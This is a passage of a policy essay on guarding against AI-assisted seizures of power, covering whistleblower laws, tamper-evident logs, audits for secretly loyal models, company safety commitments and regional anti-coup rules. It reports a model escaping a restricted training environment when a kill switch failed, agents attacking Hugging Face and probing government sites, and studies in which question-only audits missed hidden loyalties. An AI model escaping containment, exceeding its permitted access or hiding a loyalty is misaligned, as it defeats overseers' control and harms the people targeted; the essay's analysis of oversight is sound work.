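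Davidson and colleagues suggest making up some of the loss by having AI systems alert independent people when a user asks for help with a coup. But a system that handled a billion requests a day and wrongly flagged one in a million would produce 1,000 false reports every day. Human reviewers could handle that many. If they worked for the chief executive, though, the alerts would go no further than him.

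### What the law protects

The laws now in force or about to take effect protect some whistleblowers and require companies to report some incidents.

| Law | Deadline for incident reports | Who can safely report, and what |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Any employee, about breaches of the law; safety staff, about catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | No protection of its own, though the state's general law is fairly broad |
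| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Covered employees, about breaches of the act |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Without undue delay | Employees, contractors and suppliers, about breaches of the AI Act |

California's SB 53 gives a company only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* praises the law for letting covered safety staff report dangers that break no law, but describes several gaps. SB 53 does not protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The labour commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, which is 0.002 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the law treats as large. The employee can also sue for damages, which may worry the company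 more.

The most serious gap for present purposes is the definition of catastrophic risk. California and Illinois count only risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York raises the casualty threshold to 100 people. All three states also limit the term to risks from models that help make weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of their developer or user, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

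Most of these provisions don't cover a chief executive who plans a coup with obedient AI, because a human directs the crimes and the models remain under their developer's control. A secretly loyal model might count as escaping its user's control, but a well-planned coup could kill nobody and do very little damage. California also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

Employees may still be able to report circumvention as a breach of the law, because companies must publish safety frameworks and follow them. If a company promised in its framework to log all internal use of its models, including use by executives, an employee in California could report an unlogged account as a breach. LawAI notes that employees can also report false statements about catastrophic risk, or a missing incident report. Legislators could make such reporting much more useful by specifying what companies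 must promise about access in their frameworks.

All three state laws apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, so employees of other developers cannot rely on them. LawAI reported in January 2026 that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed that threshold.

New York dropped provisions for outside audits and whistleblowers late in the process, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version kept the 72-hour deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts with California's 15 days.

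Europe protects more people. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, as eucrim had reported it would in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The directive protects contractors, suppliers and whistleblowers' relatives. LawAI considers protection for relatives important in places like the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to implement the directive. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure online tool for reporting breaches. But the AI Act exempts military and national security systems, so an engineer who found a hidden loyalty in a purely military system might have no breach of the act to report.

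The United States has no equivalent federal law for private companies. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Preparations for a coup would fit that description much better than they fit California's. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which would also protect contractors. Congress had passed neither by August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote. It has been slow with AI bills in general, and none of the 11 that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

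Federal employees already have protection under the same "substantial and specific" standard. But many would take their concerns to an inspector general, so a president who dismisses the inspectors general also closes one of the routes whistleblowers use.

### Logs that executives cannot rewrite

A whistleblower's account is easier to believe if records support it. Davidson and colleagues want companies to log how their own staff use AI, including who each user is and what their job involves, and to review the logs for suspicious patterns. They also want several people to approve any use of a model without safety training, even when a senior executive asks for it.

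A log is of little use if the chief executive can edit it. Engineers can prevent silent edits by adding to each entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an entry from March then changes every fingerprint after it. If an outside auditor receives the latest fingerprint every night, the company cannot change the March entry without the auditor noticing.

This method cannot reveal work that nobody logged. Auditors can look for unlogged work by comparing the logs with the total capacity of the company's chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and its logs account for 2.2 million. Electricity readings would show whether the chips were idle or in heavy use during the missing 200,000 chip-hours. If they were in heavy use, somebody ran work without logging it. The disclosures of compute use that Larsen and Dean propose would give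 auditors the totals for this comparison.

The comparison would catch a secret training run, but probably not a chief executive who regularly asks an unreleased model for political advice, because those conversations use very little compute. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing logs afterwards has a related weakness. It helps mainly if a plotter needs many harmful answers from a model, but a military system might need to go wrong only once.

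Companies also have reasons to keep few records. Logging slows people down, and a court can order a company to hand over its logs. A legal duty to keep logs would remove the option of not keeping them. For governments, Longview Philanthropy suggests requiring agencies to retain officials' conversations with AI, and records of what AI agents do for them, as official documents.

### What audits can and cannot find

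Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, an independent auditor will check every year whether each company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The company must send the report to the attorney general and publish a redacted version within 30 days. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for each later one.

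These audits will cover part of the problem. Illinois requires companies to explain how they protect unreleased models from "unauthorized modification", which could include someone tampering with a model's loyalties. But a chief executive can usually authorise his own changes, so auditors would need to check who can give permission as well as whether somebody gave it. Annual audits would also be far too infrequent if AI research sped up as much as in Davidson's fast scenario.

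The European Union's AI Office can act between audits. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Looking for a secret loyalty is harder than checking paperwork. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports experiments on fairly small models in which auditors who could only question a model mostly missed its loyalty, while checks of the training data did better. In an earlier exercise cited by Davidson and colleagues, a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, but teams with access to the training data succeeded.

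Passing an audit means little unless the auditors had good access. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is secretly loyal. If the audit would catch such a loyalty one time in ten, passing lowers the chance only to 0.9 per cent. If it would catch it eight times in ten, passing lowers the chance to 0.2 per cent. A defence ministry should ask what the auditors could see before relying on their conclusion, and should treat a supplier's refusal to open its training data as a reason to buy elsewhere.

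Some companies will refuse to give outside auditors full access to their models, to protect trade secrets. As a fallback, Davidson and colleagues suggest that an internal team audit the model with full access while outsiders audit it with less. This is better than no audit, but the internal team works for the person it may need to expose.

### Piecing things together from public records

Even people without legal powers can learn a good deal from contracts, court filings, lobbying records, job advertisements and staff departures. In 2026 Longview Philanthropy invited proposals for "situation monitoring", including independent teams working from open sources. It wanted them to track how governments actually use AI in critical functions, whether companies change their internal policies, and how governments and companies deal with each other, especially where one pressures the other or both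 want to keep an agreement secret.

The Future of Life Institute also funds similar work. Its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* lists 13 projects, including one by CalMatters and The Markup that will track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, and another that will build an index of how AI helps governments of all kinds concentrate power.

Open-source monitoring is best at detecting change. A company may have a good reason to drop a sentence about government use from its public policy, but a journalist has reason to investigate if, in the same month, the company wins a large defence contract and its head of policy resigns. Such monitoring would not reveal what a chief executive does on a private account, but it could help auditors and legislators decide where to look.

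The new laws give outside monitors limited information. Under SB 53, California's public records law does not cover incident reports, employees' reports or companies' assessments of risks from internal use, according to a copy of the bill on Counsel Stack. From 2027 the state will publish a summary of incidents, but Johnson (2025) reports that the summary will not identify the models involved. Illinois will also collect regular summaries of the risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

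Some secrecy is sensible, since someone might learn from an incident report how to repeat the incident. But either state could publish which companies had filed their reports, and when, without revealing what the reports contain.

### When a report does not arrive

A public list of required reports and their due dates would let everyone notice when one is missing. Plotters can often keep evidence from outsiders, but they cannot easily hide that a report is overdue. Legislators could therefore make a missed deadline a tripwire, so that a company gains nothing by withholding bad news.

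Treating late reports as alarms produces false alarms. Suppose 20 companies each file a report every quarter, and 5 per cent of the reports are late for innocent reasons such as illness or computer failure. That makes four false alarms a year. If one of the companies conceals something serious once every ten years, and this also triggers an alarm, only one alarm in 41, or 2.4 per cent, is real. With the costs assumed earlier, that is barely enough to justify an inspection and far too low to justify a shutdown.

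A reminder and ten days' grace would lead to far fewer false alarms, but would also give a plotter ten more days. If nine in ten of the innocent companies filed in that time, there would be four false alarms in a decade instead of 40, and one alarm in five would be real.

A missing incident report is hard to notice, because a company that had no incidents wouldn't file one either. Legislators could address this by requiring companies to sign a statement for every quarter in which nothing happened. A plotter could lie, but the lie would be an offence, and every employee who knew about it would have something specific to report. Redactions need not count as missing information if a trusted outsider has read the full text, as METR's staff had before Anthropic redacted much of their evidence.

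Some internet companies have revealed secret government demands, which they could not lawfully disclose, by no longer stating that they had received none. In January 2015 Reddit stated that it had never received a national security letter or certain other classified requests for information about its users. Its next annual report left the statement out, and its chief executive declined to explain. AI companies could similarly declare every quarter that no government had secretly asked them to change a model's behaviour or to give particular officials special access. If a company dropped this declaration, readers would learn that something had happened but not what, and it is unclear whether a government could force the company to keep publishing the declaration after it became false.

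### Monitoring that could help a dictator

A log that exposes a presidential aide asking an AI system how to dissolve parliament will also expose an opposition lawyer asking how to stop him. Anyone who misused the tools for finding plots could identify journalists' sources, dissidents and whistleblowers. Longview Philanthropy gives a similar warning about its own proposals for protecting models, which states could misuse to control how companies train AI. The objection to monitoring is strong because many of the people who might seize power would inherit any existing monitoring system.

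One way to detect circumvention is to focus monitoring on the few people who can use a company's unreleased models or command a fleet of armed drones. If there are 200 of them, auditors can examine those 200 closely and leave the company's millions of customers alone. Senior officials and executives would give up some privacy at work, as bank traders do when their employers record their calls.

Auditors can also learn the answer to a question without seeing all the data behind it, an approach known as structured transparency. An auditor might ask whether anyone used an unreleased model without a second person's approval last month. A program inside the company would check the logs and return only yes or no, with proof that it had checked all of them. The auditor could ask for names only if the answer was yes. Davidson and colleagues mention a more flexible version, in which auditors question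 an AI system that can read confidential data but cannot leak it. That system would have to come from someone other than the company under audit, because the company's own system might be loyal to the people being audited.

Longview Philanthropy also proposes legal limits, such as requiring a judge's permission to open government AI logs and restricting what anyone may use them for. Engineers can reinforce these limits by encrypting the logs and dividing the key, so that nobody can read an entry unless a judge, the company and an auditor appointed by the opposition all agree. But any one of them could then block a genuine investigation. Requiring only two of the three to agree would avoid that, but would let a judge and a company that both favoured the president read the logs without the auditor's agreement.

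These designs work best when auditors know what to ask, but a plotter may do something nobody thought to ask about. An employee who finds it strange that the chief executive has started working alone at night can report it without being asked. That is a reason to keep whistleblowers' reports out of the monitoring system, in a channel that neither the company nor the executive can search. A government that controlled the judges, the company and the auditors could still assemble every part of the key, so it would be safer for at least one holder to be beyond its reach, perhaps in an allied country.

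## Have AI companies kept the commitments they made in advance?

AI companies have been making promises about their future conduct since 2018. Most concern accidents and criminal misuse, and few mention seizures of power. Their record is still the best available evidence on whether a company will keep an early commitment when a rival is close behind or a government is threatening it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

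OpenAI published a charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. Its founders worried that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would leave no time for safety. They defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared their values and came close to building AGI first. They gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

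OpenAI has promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies, and no outsider can demand an answer. It has never announced that one did, although the heads of several AI companies have predicted AGI within a few years. Executives who think their own company is the most careful will rarely conclude that a competitor qualifies.

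OpenAI also gave up almost nothing by making the promise in 2018, when it had no commercial products. By September 2026 it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Investors who buy in at that valuation expect the company to keep competing.

OpenAI made another early promise that bears more directly on concentrated power. In 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had explained that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong ones. This is a weak reason, because the cap is needed if one company does dominate, and otherwise it may never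 take effect and costs investors little.

### What the safety frameworks require

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments about dangerous models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks, and all three have since revised them.

| Company and date of first version | Original commitment | Later version |
|---|---|---|
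| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training if models become dangerous faster than the company can put the required safeguards in place | February 2026: publish regular risk reports and a safety roadmap, and delay development only in limited circumstances |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Don't release a model that still scores "high" for risk after safeguards, or keep developing one that still scores "critical" | April 2025: release a model with "high" capability only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
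| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Test for "critical capability levels" and prepare a response when a model comes close to one | September 2025: review the safety case before releasing a model that has reached such a level, and before some large internal uses |

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took about six.

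When models first reached the thresholds, the companies mostly did what they had said they would. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections. OpenAI took similar precautions two months later with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe biological harm. Both companies acted on the possibility of harm, as the threshold rule recommends when a response requires little sacrifice. These responses required fairly little, because the companies could still sell the models with extra filters and tighter security.

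### How the companies weakened their promises

Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The new version excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, while the older wording had been less clear about them. The change may have been realistic, since few companies could keep their models safe from a skilled employee with access to them. But Davidson and colleagues want security that holds against a project's own senior executives, which the revised standard does not require.

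In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would handle political misuse through its usage rules. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since 2024.

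Clauses that let a company drop a safeguard if a competitor drops it look sensible for each company alone, but they weaken the companies' promises as a group. Suppose three companies each have a 10 per cent chance of dropping a safeguard in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three drop it is 0.1 per cent. If each also drops it as soon as another does, that chance rises to about 27 per cent, which is the chance that at least one of them would have dropped it independently.

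Promises about resources have been even harder to check. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, but no outsider could measure whether it did. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible within a year, and former employees told *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to that share.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

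Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In place of the old promise, it publishes safety goals and grades itself against them. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months, some of which outsiders review.

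Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it hoped in 2023, and it could not meet the strictest security requirements without help from government or the rest of the industry. It also argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world might become less safe.

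Anthropic is unwilling to stop alone, like an officer who will refuse an unlawful order only if enough colleagues also refuse. Its original promise was supposed to help change the situation by persuading competitors and legislators that a pause was possible. Its argument would be reasonable if it only wanted the best outcome in each situation, but it doesn't account for that purpose. If a company says it will stop only when it is ahead, its rivals have no reason to expect restraint from it while it is behind.

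The new condition is also hard to apply. Anthropic's lead on Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026 lasted about a week. Whether it was leading the race that week depends on which tests one trusts and on what rivals had built but not released. Anthropic itself decides whether the condition is met.

Chris Painter of METR, the evaluator that later assessed Anthropic's research speed, welcomed the emphasis on public reporting. But he warned that without sharp thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. This is the same problem that salami tactics pose, but it can arise without anyone intending it.

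### No threshold for who controls the model

The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between 2023 and early 2026 all base their thresholds on what a model can do. None sets a limit on how few people may use the best model, or on how much of a country's armed forces may depend on it. OpenAI did promise in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but it didn't say how to recognise such uses.

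The closest thing to a tripwire against a seizure of power is the threshold Anthropic's policy sets for AI that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic justifies it partly by the danger of sudden shifts in the global balance of power. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. Someone trying to seize power could use either ability, but the same rules would apply whether a company's chief executive alone directed such a model or the company shared it with Congress.

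Developers usually respond to a dangerous model by restricting access to it, which may even make this problem worse. The restriction is a sensible way to keep the model from terrorists, but it leaves a few insiders with exclusive access. A company could, for example, add a rule that if access to its most capable model has been limited to fewer than 100 people for more than two months, it must also give access to evaluators chosen by several outside institutions.

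### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 11 September 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a staff meeting at which Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Nine days later, one of OpenAI's internal research models escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, without waiting for its rivals.

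In September, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its latest models, within hours of disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. It was the company's second pause that summer. The first followed a cyberattack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the security improvements made after that attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected to have to pause again.

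OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of the company's head of safety systems. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

So a leading company can stop under competitive pressure, at least briefly. But it lost little ground in eleven days, because the frontier normally advances about 0.4 points on Epoch's index in that time. If research ran nine times as fast, the frontier would advance nearly four points during the same pause, and a company would find the decision to stop much harder.

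OpenAI's fixes were useful, but it also decided without outsiders whether they were enough to restart. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI reported on 23 October, three weeks after the restart, that it had moved this work to offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, which revealed several weaknesses. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it added that it could now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

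Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes company emails, obtained by The New York Times, in which staff raised security concerns well before the Hugging Face attack. Executives had pressed for faster testing, and the stronger checks did not take place. A class action over the attack is also under way in California. A court can order OpenAI to produce documents, a power that none of the company's own commitments gives anyone.

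### Anthropic crosses its research threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had crossed one of its own thresholds. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI progress, and it applies whether Anthropic observes the acceleration or only expects it. The company said it had relied on its expectations for future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

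This was the kind of early warning a good tripwire should give, and an outside evaluator, METR, had helped to produce it. Five days earlier, METR had published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed after seeing the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public.

Anthropic responded mostly with more disclosure and a promise of wider access for evaluators, which was proportionate to an ambiguous sign. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before the filing, and its revised policy no longer required it to stop. Under the 2023 policy, it would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate or pause.

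The choice of document may matter as much as the finding. A company risks embarrassment if it misleads the public in a blog post, but if it misleads investors in a share prospectus, they can sue and the securities regulator can take action.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Officials said they had no plans for either use but would not let a supplier forbid them.

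Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He objected more narrowly to autonomous weapons, because he thought current models were too unreliable for them, and he offered to help the department improve reliability.

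On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5.01 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth threatened otherwise to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused, and pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

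President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the president's order and one designation, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, partly because it did not want to manage military purchasing during a conflict. Both rulings were provisional. By 29 September relations had improved enough for Amodei to join Trump at the White House and sign an agreement on AI safety.

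Other suppliers gave the department all or most of what it wanted. xAI had already accepted the department's terms. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks, and Altman said it contained the same two limits. But the agreement allowed all lawful uses and relied largely on existing law to define the limits. After an outcry, OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and Microsoft backed Anthropic's lawsuit. In February 2025, Google had dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, citing global competition.

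Anthropic kept its promise, but the department could still get similar AI from other suppliers. If each of four suppliers independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing an order, all four would refuse only about 6 per cent of the time. One company's refusal works better as a warning than as a way to block an order. Because Anthropic refused in public, Congress and voters learned what the department had asked for while there was still time to debate it.

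### Should a company set such limits?

There is a serious case against letting an AI company decide which wars and investigations its products may support. A company that makes those decisions is exercising political power, and nobody elected Amodei to do that, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law. If a country depended on one such company, the company's chief executive would have a veto over defence policy, which should worry anyone concerned about a few people controlling AI. A commander who relies on a model in combat also needs to know about any disagreement with the supplier before the operation begins.

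These are good reasons for a government to reject the terms and buy from someone else, but much weaker reasons to punish the seller, since a contractor that declines work is not giving orders to the army. The word "lawful" is also less reassuring than it sounds when the executive branch interprets the law for itself and courts may not rule for years. An elected leader who wanted to seize power would make the same democratic argument against a supplier that refused to help.

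The best solution would be for Congress to write both limits into law, so that they bind every supplier and every president, whatever Anthropic's opinion. Until then, a company's refusal is a poor substitute for legislation but better than no limit at all.

### The "morally binding" White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The text fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

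| Layer | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent unintended hacking |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of these and make sure the company fixes any problems |

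The accord describes standing duties but names no capability, event or date that would require a company to pause or to tell anyone outside. The closest thing to a trigger is an auditor finding that a control has failed, after which the board committee should make sure someone repairs it. The four layers set no deadline for the repair and give regulators and the public no role.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Trump's list of agencies that would pursue wrongdoers included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive the public about their practices. The signatories say it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and both Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called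 the accord a start. Basu notes that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, treated it more as finished work.

That leaves enforcement to the boards. OpenAI's board used its full legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire them. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could soon replace a committee that defied him. The accord might still catch careless engineering, because chief executives usually want to hear about it. It would do little against a chief executive who was trying to seize power, and a model that served one person's ambitions could pass an audit of whether the controls worked as intended.

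Earlier voluntary promises have a mixed record. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists 15 companies that had agreed by September of that year to test models before release, guard against insider threats and label AI-generated content. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later graded the signatories, by then 16, on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent overall, but only 17 per cent for securing their models. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but a promise is of limited use if nobody can verify that it was kept.

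Commentators on the new accord differ mainly over what should come next. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* argues that voluntary rules were never meant to be permanent and could lead to a decade of commitments with no enforceable accountability. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability and regulation. Meanwhile, companies are still signing new pledges. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that in December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development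 that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

### Why some promises held

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and kept its limits on military use in the same week of February 2026, so the company's character cannot explain the difference. Part of the explanation is how much it stood to lose. Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier by pausing, while the military contract was worth less than 2 per cent of its annual revenue at the time, although the government's retaliation threatened much more. Anthropic also knew exactly what would break the military promise, which was signing a contract that allowed two named uses. Deciding whether a model had crossed a safety threshold required interpretation, which left room for an executive under pressure to read the evidence more generously.

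Some promises held because outsiders could enforce them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to end its non-profit parent's control of the business. It dropped the plans in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Under the final deal that October, the non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee kept the power to halt a release. The attorneys general had leverage that no signatory of the White House accord has, because OpenAI badly wanted to restructure and needed them not to block it. But the same restructuring ended the cap on profits, so enforcers may also bargain promises away.

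California's SB 53 gives other promises some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Legislators could close most of this gap by requiring 90 days' notice before any weakening takes effect, while letting companies tighten their rules at once. Under such a rule, Anthropic's change of 14 May 2025 would not have applied until 12 August, and the company would have had to meet the old security standard for Claude Opus 4 or delay its release. A company that found one of its rules was doing harm would then have to ask a regulator for an exemption, and the regulator could publish the request.

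## Do agreed penalties between states deter seizures of power?

Regional organisations in Africa, the Americas and Europe have agreed in advance what counts as an attack on democracy in a member state and how the other members may respond. These agreements are the closest existing model for an international tripwire, and researchers have tested whether some of the older ones work.

### How the rules work

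The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, which took effect in 2012, has the most detailed list of triggers. Article 23, reproduced in the African Court's *Definitions of unconstitutional changes of government*, names five: coups, interventions by mercenaries, takeovers by armed rebels, an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free and fair election, and changes to the constitution or the law that infringe the principles of democratic change of government.

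If diplomacy fails, the African Union (AU) suspends the state. The people responsible may not stand in the elections that restore civilian rule, and the AU's heads of state can add economic sanctions. The West African bloc ECOWAS goes further, because a 1999 protocol lets it send troops when someone overthrows an elected government or tries to.

The Inter-American Democratic Charter, which the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted in 2001, covers any unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order and any unconstitutional "alteration" that seriously impairs it. Under the European Union's Article 7, governments can first declare a clear risk that a member will seriously breach the EU's values, and later find that it has seriously and persistently breached them.

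| Rules | Who must agree to suspend | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| African Charter | The AU's 15-member Peace and Security Council | Suspension from the AU, possibly with sanctions |
| Inter-American Democratic Charter | Two-thirds of OAS members | Suspension from the OAS |
| EU Article 7 | Every other government to find a breach, then a qualified majority | Loss of voting rights |

The voting rules strongly affect whether penalties are imposed. If each of the 26 other EU governments independently had a 95 per cent chance of voting against an offender, the chance of a unanimous vote would be only 26 per cent, and one committed ally would reduce it to zero. A two-thirds majority can also be hard to reach. The OAS suspended Honduras within a week of the 2009 coup there, but in 2018 only 19 members supported a resolution against Venezuela's government that could have led to the country's suspension.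 Suspension needed 24 votes.

### Elections after coups

Before 1990, most leaders who took power in a coup kept it. Goemans and Marinov (2008), in *Putsch for Democracy*, found that most successful coups between 1991 and 2001 led to competitive elections within five years. They attribute the change to outside pressure. After the Cold War, Western governments no longer needed anti-communist dictators and could demand elections in return for aid.

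In *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) used a country's dependence on Western aid to measure the Western pressure on it to hold elections after a coup. After the Cold War, the countries that depended most on aid held competitive elections soonest after their coups. Between 1960 and 1990, aid had made no such difference. If aid had simply gone to countries more inclined to hold elections anyway, the pattern should have appeared in both periods.

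The study does not settle the matter, because donors may have become better at picking promising countries after 1990, and the Cold War's end also deprived many dictators of Soviet support. It is also only indirect evidence about agreed penalties, since it concerns aid more than treaties. An election is a modest outcome too, since the coup leader can stand in it and win. If plotters know that an election in two years will satisfy foreign donors, the donors' demand may even make a coup seem less risky.

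Studying only the coups that happened can also understate how well penalties deter them. Suppose 100 groups of officers are considering a coup, and half of them would need foreign aid afterwards. A threat to cut off aid deters those 50, while the other 50 seize power and ignore demands for elections. A researcher who looked only at the 50 coups would conclude that the threat had failed, although it had halved the number of coups.

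### Did the African rules reduce coups?

Measuring deterrence requires data on how often coups occur. *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d'état* (2014) counts 88 successful coups in Africa between 1952 and 2012, including 63 before 1990 and ten after July 2000, when African governments adopted the Lomé Declaration against coups. The last row of the table adds the coups of 2020 to 2023 in Mali (two), Burkina Faso (two), Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon.

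| Period | Successful coups | Coups per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–1989 | 63 | 1.7 |
| 1990 to mid-2000 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Mid-2000 to 2012 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 2020–2023 | 8 | 2.0 |

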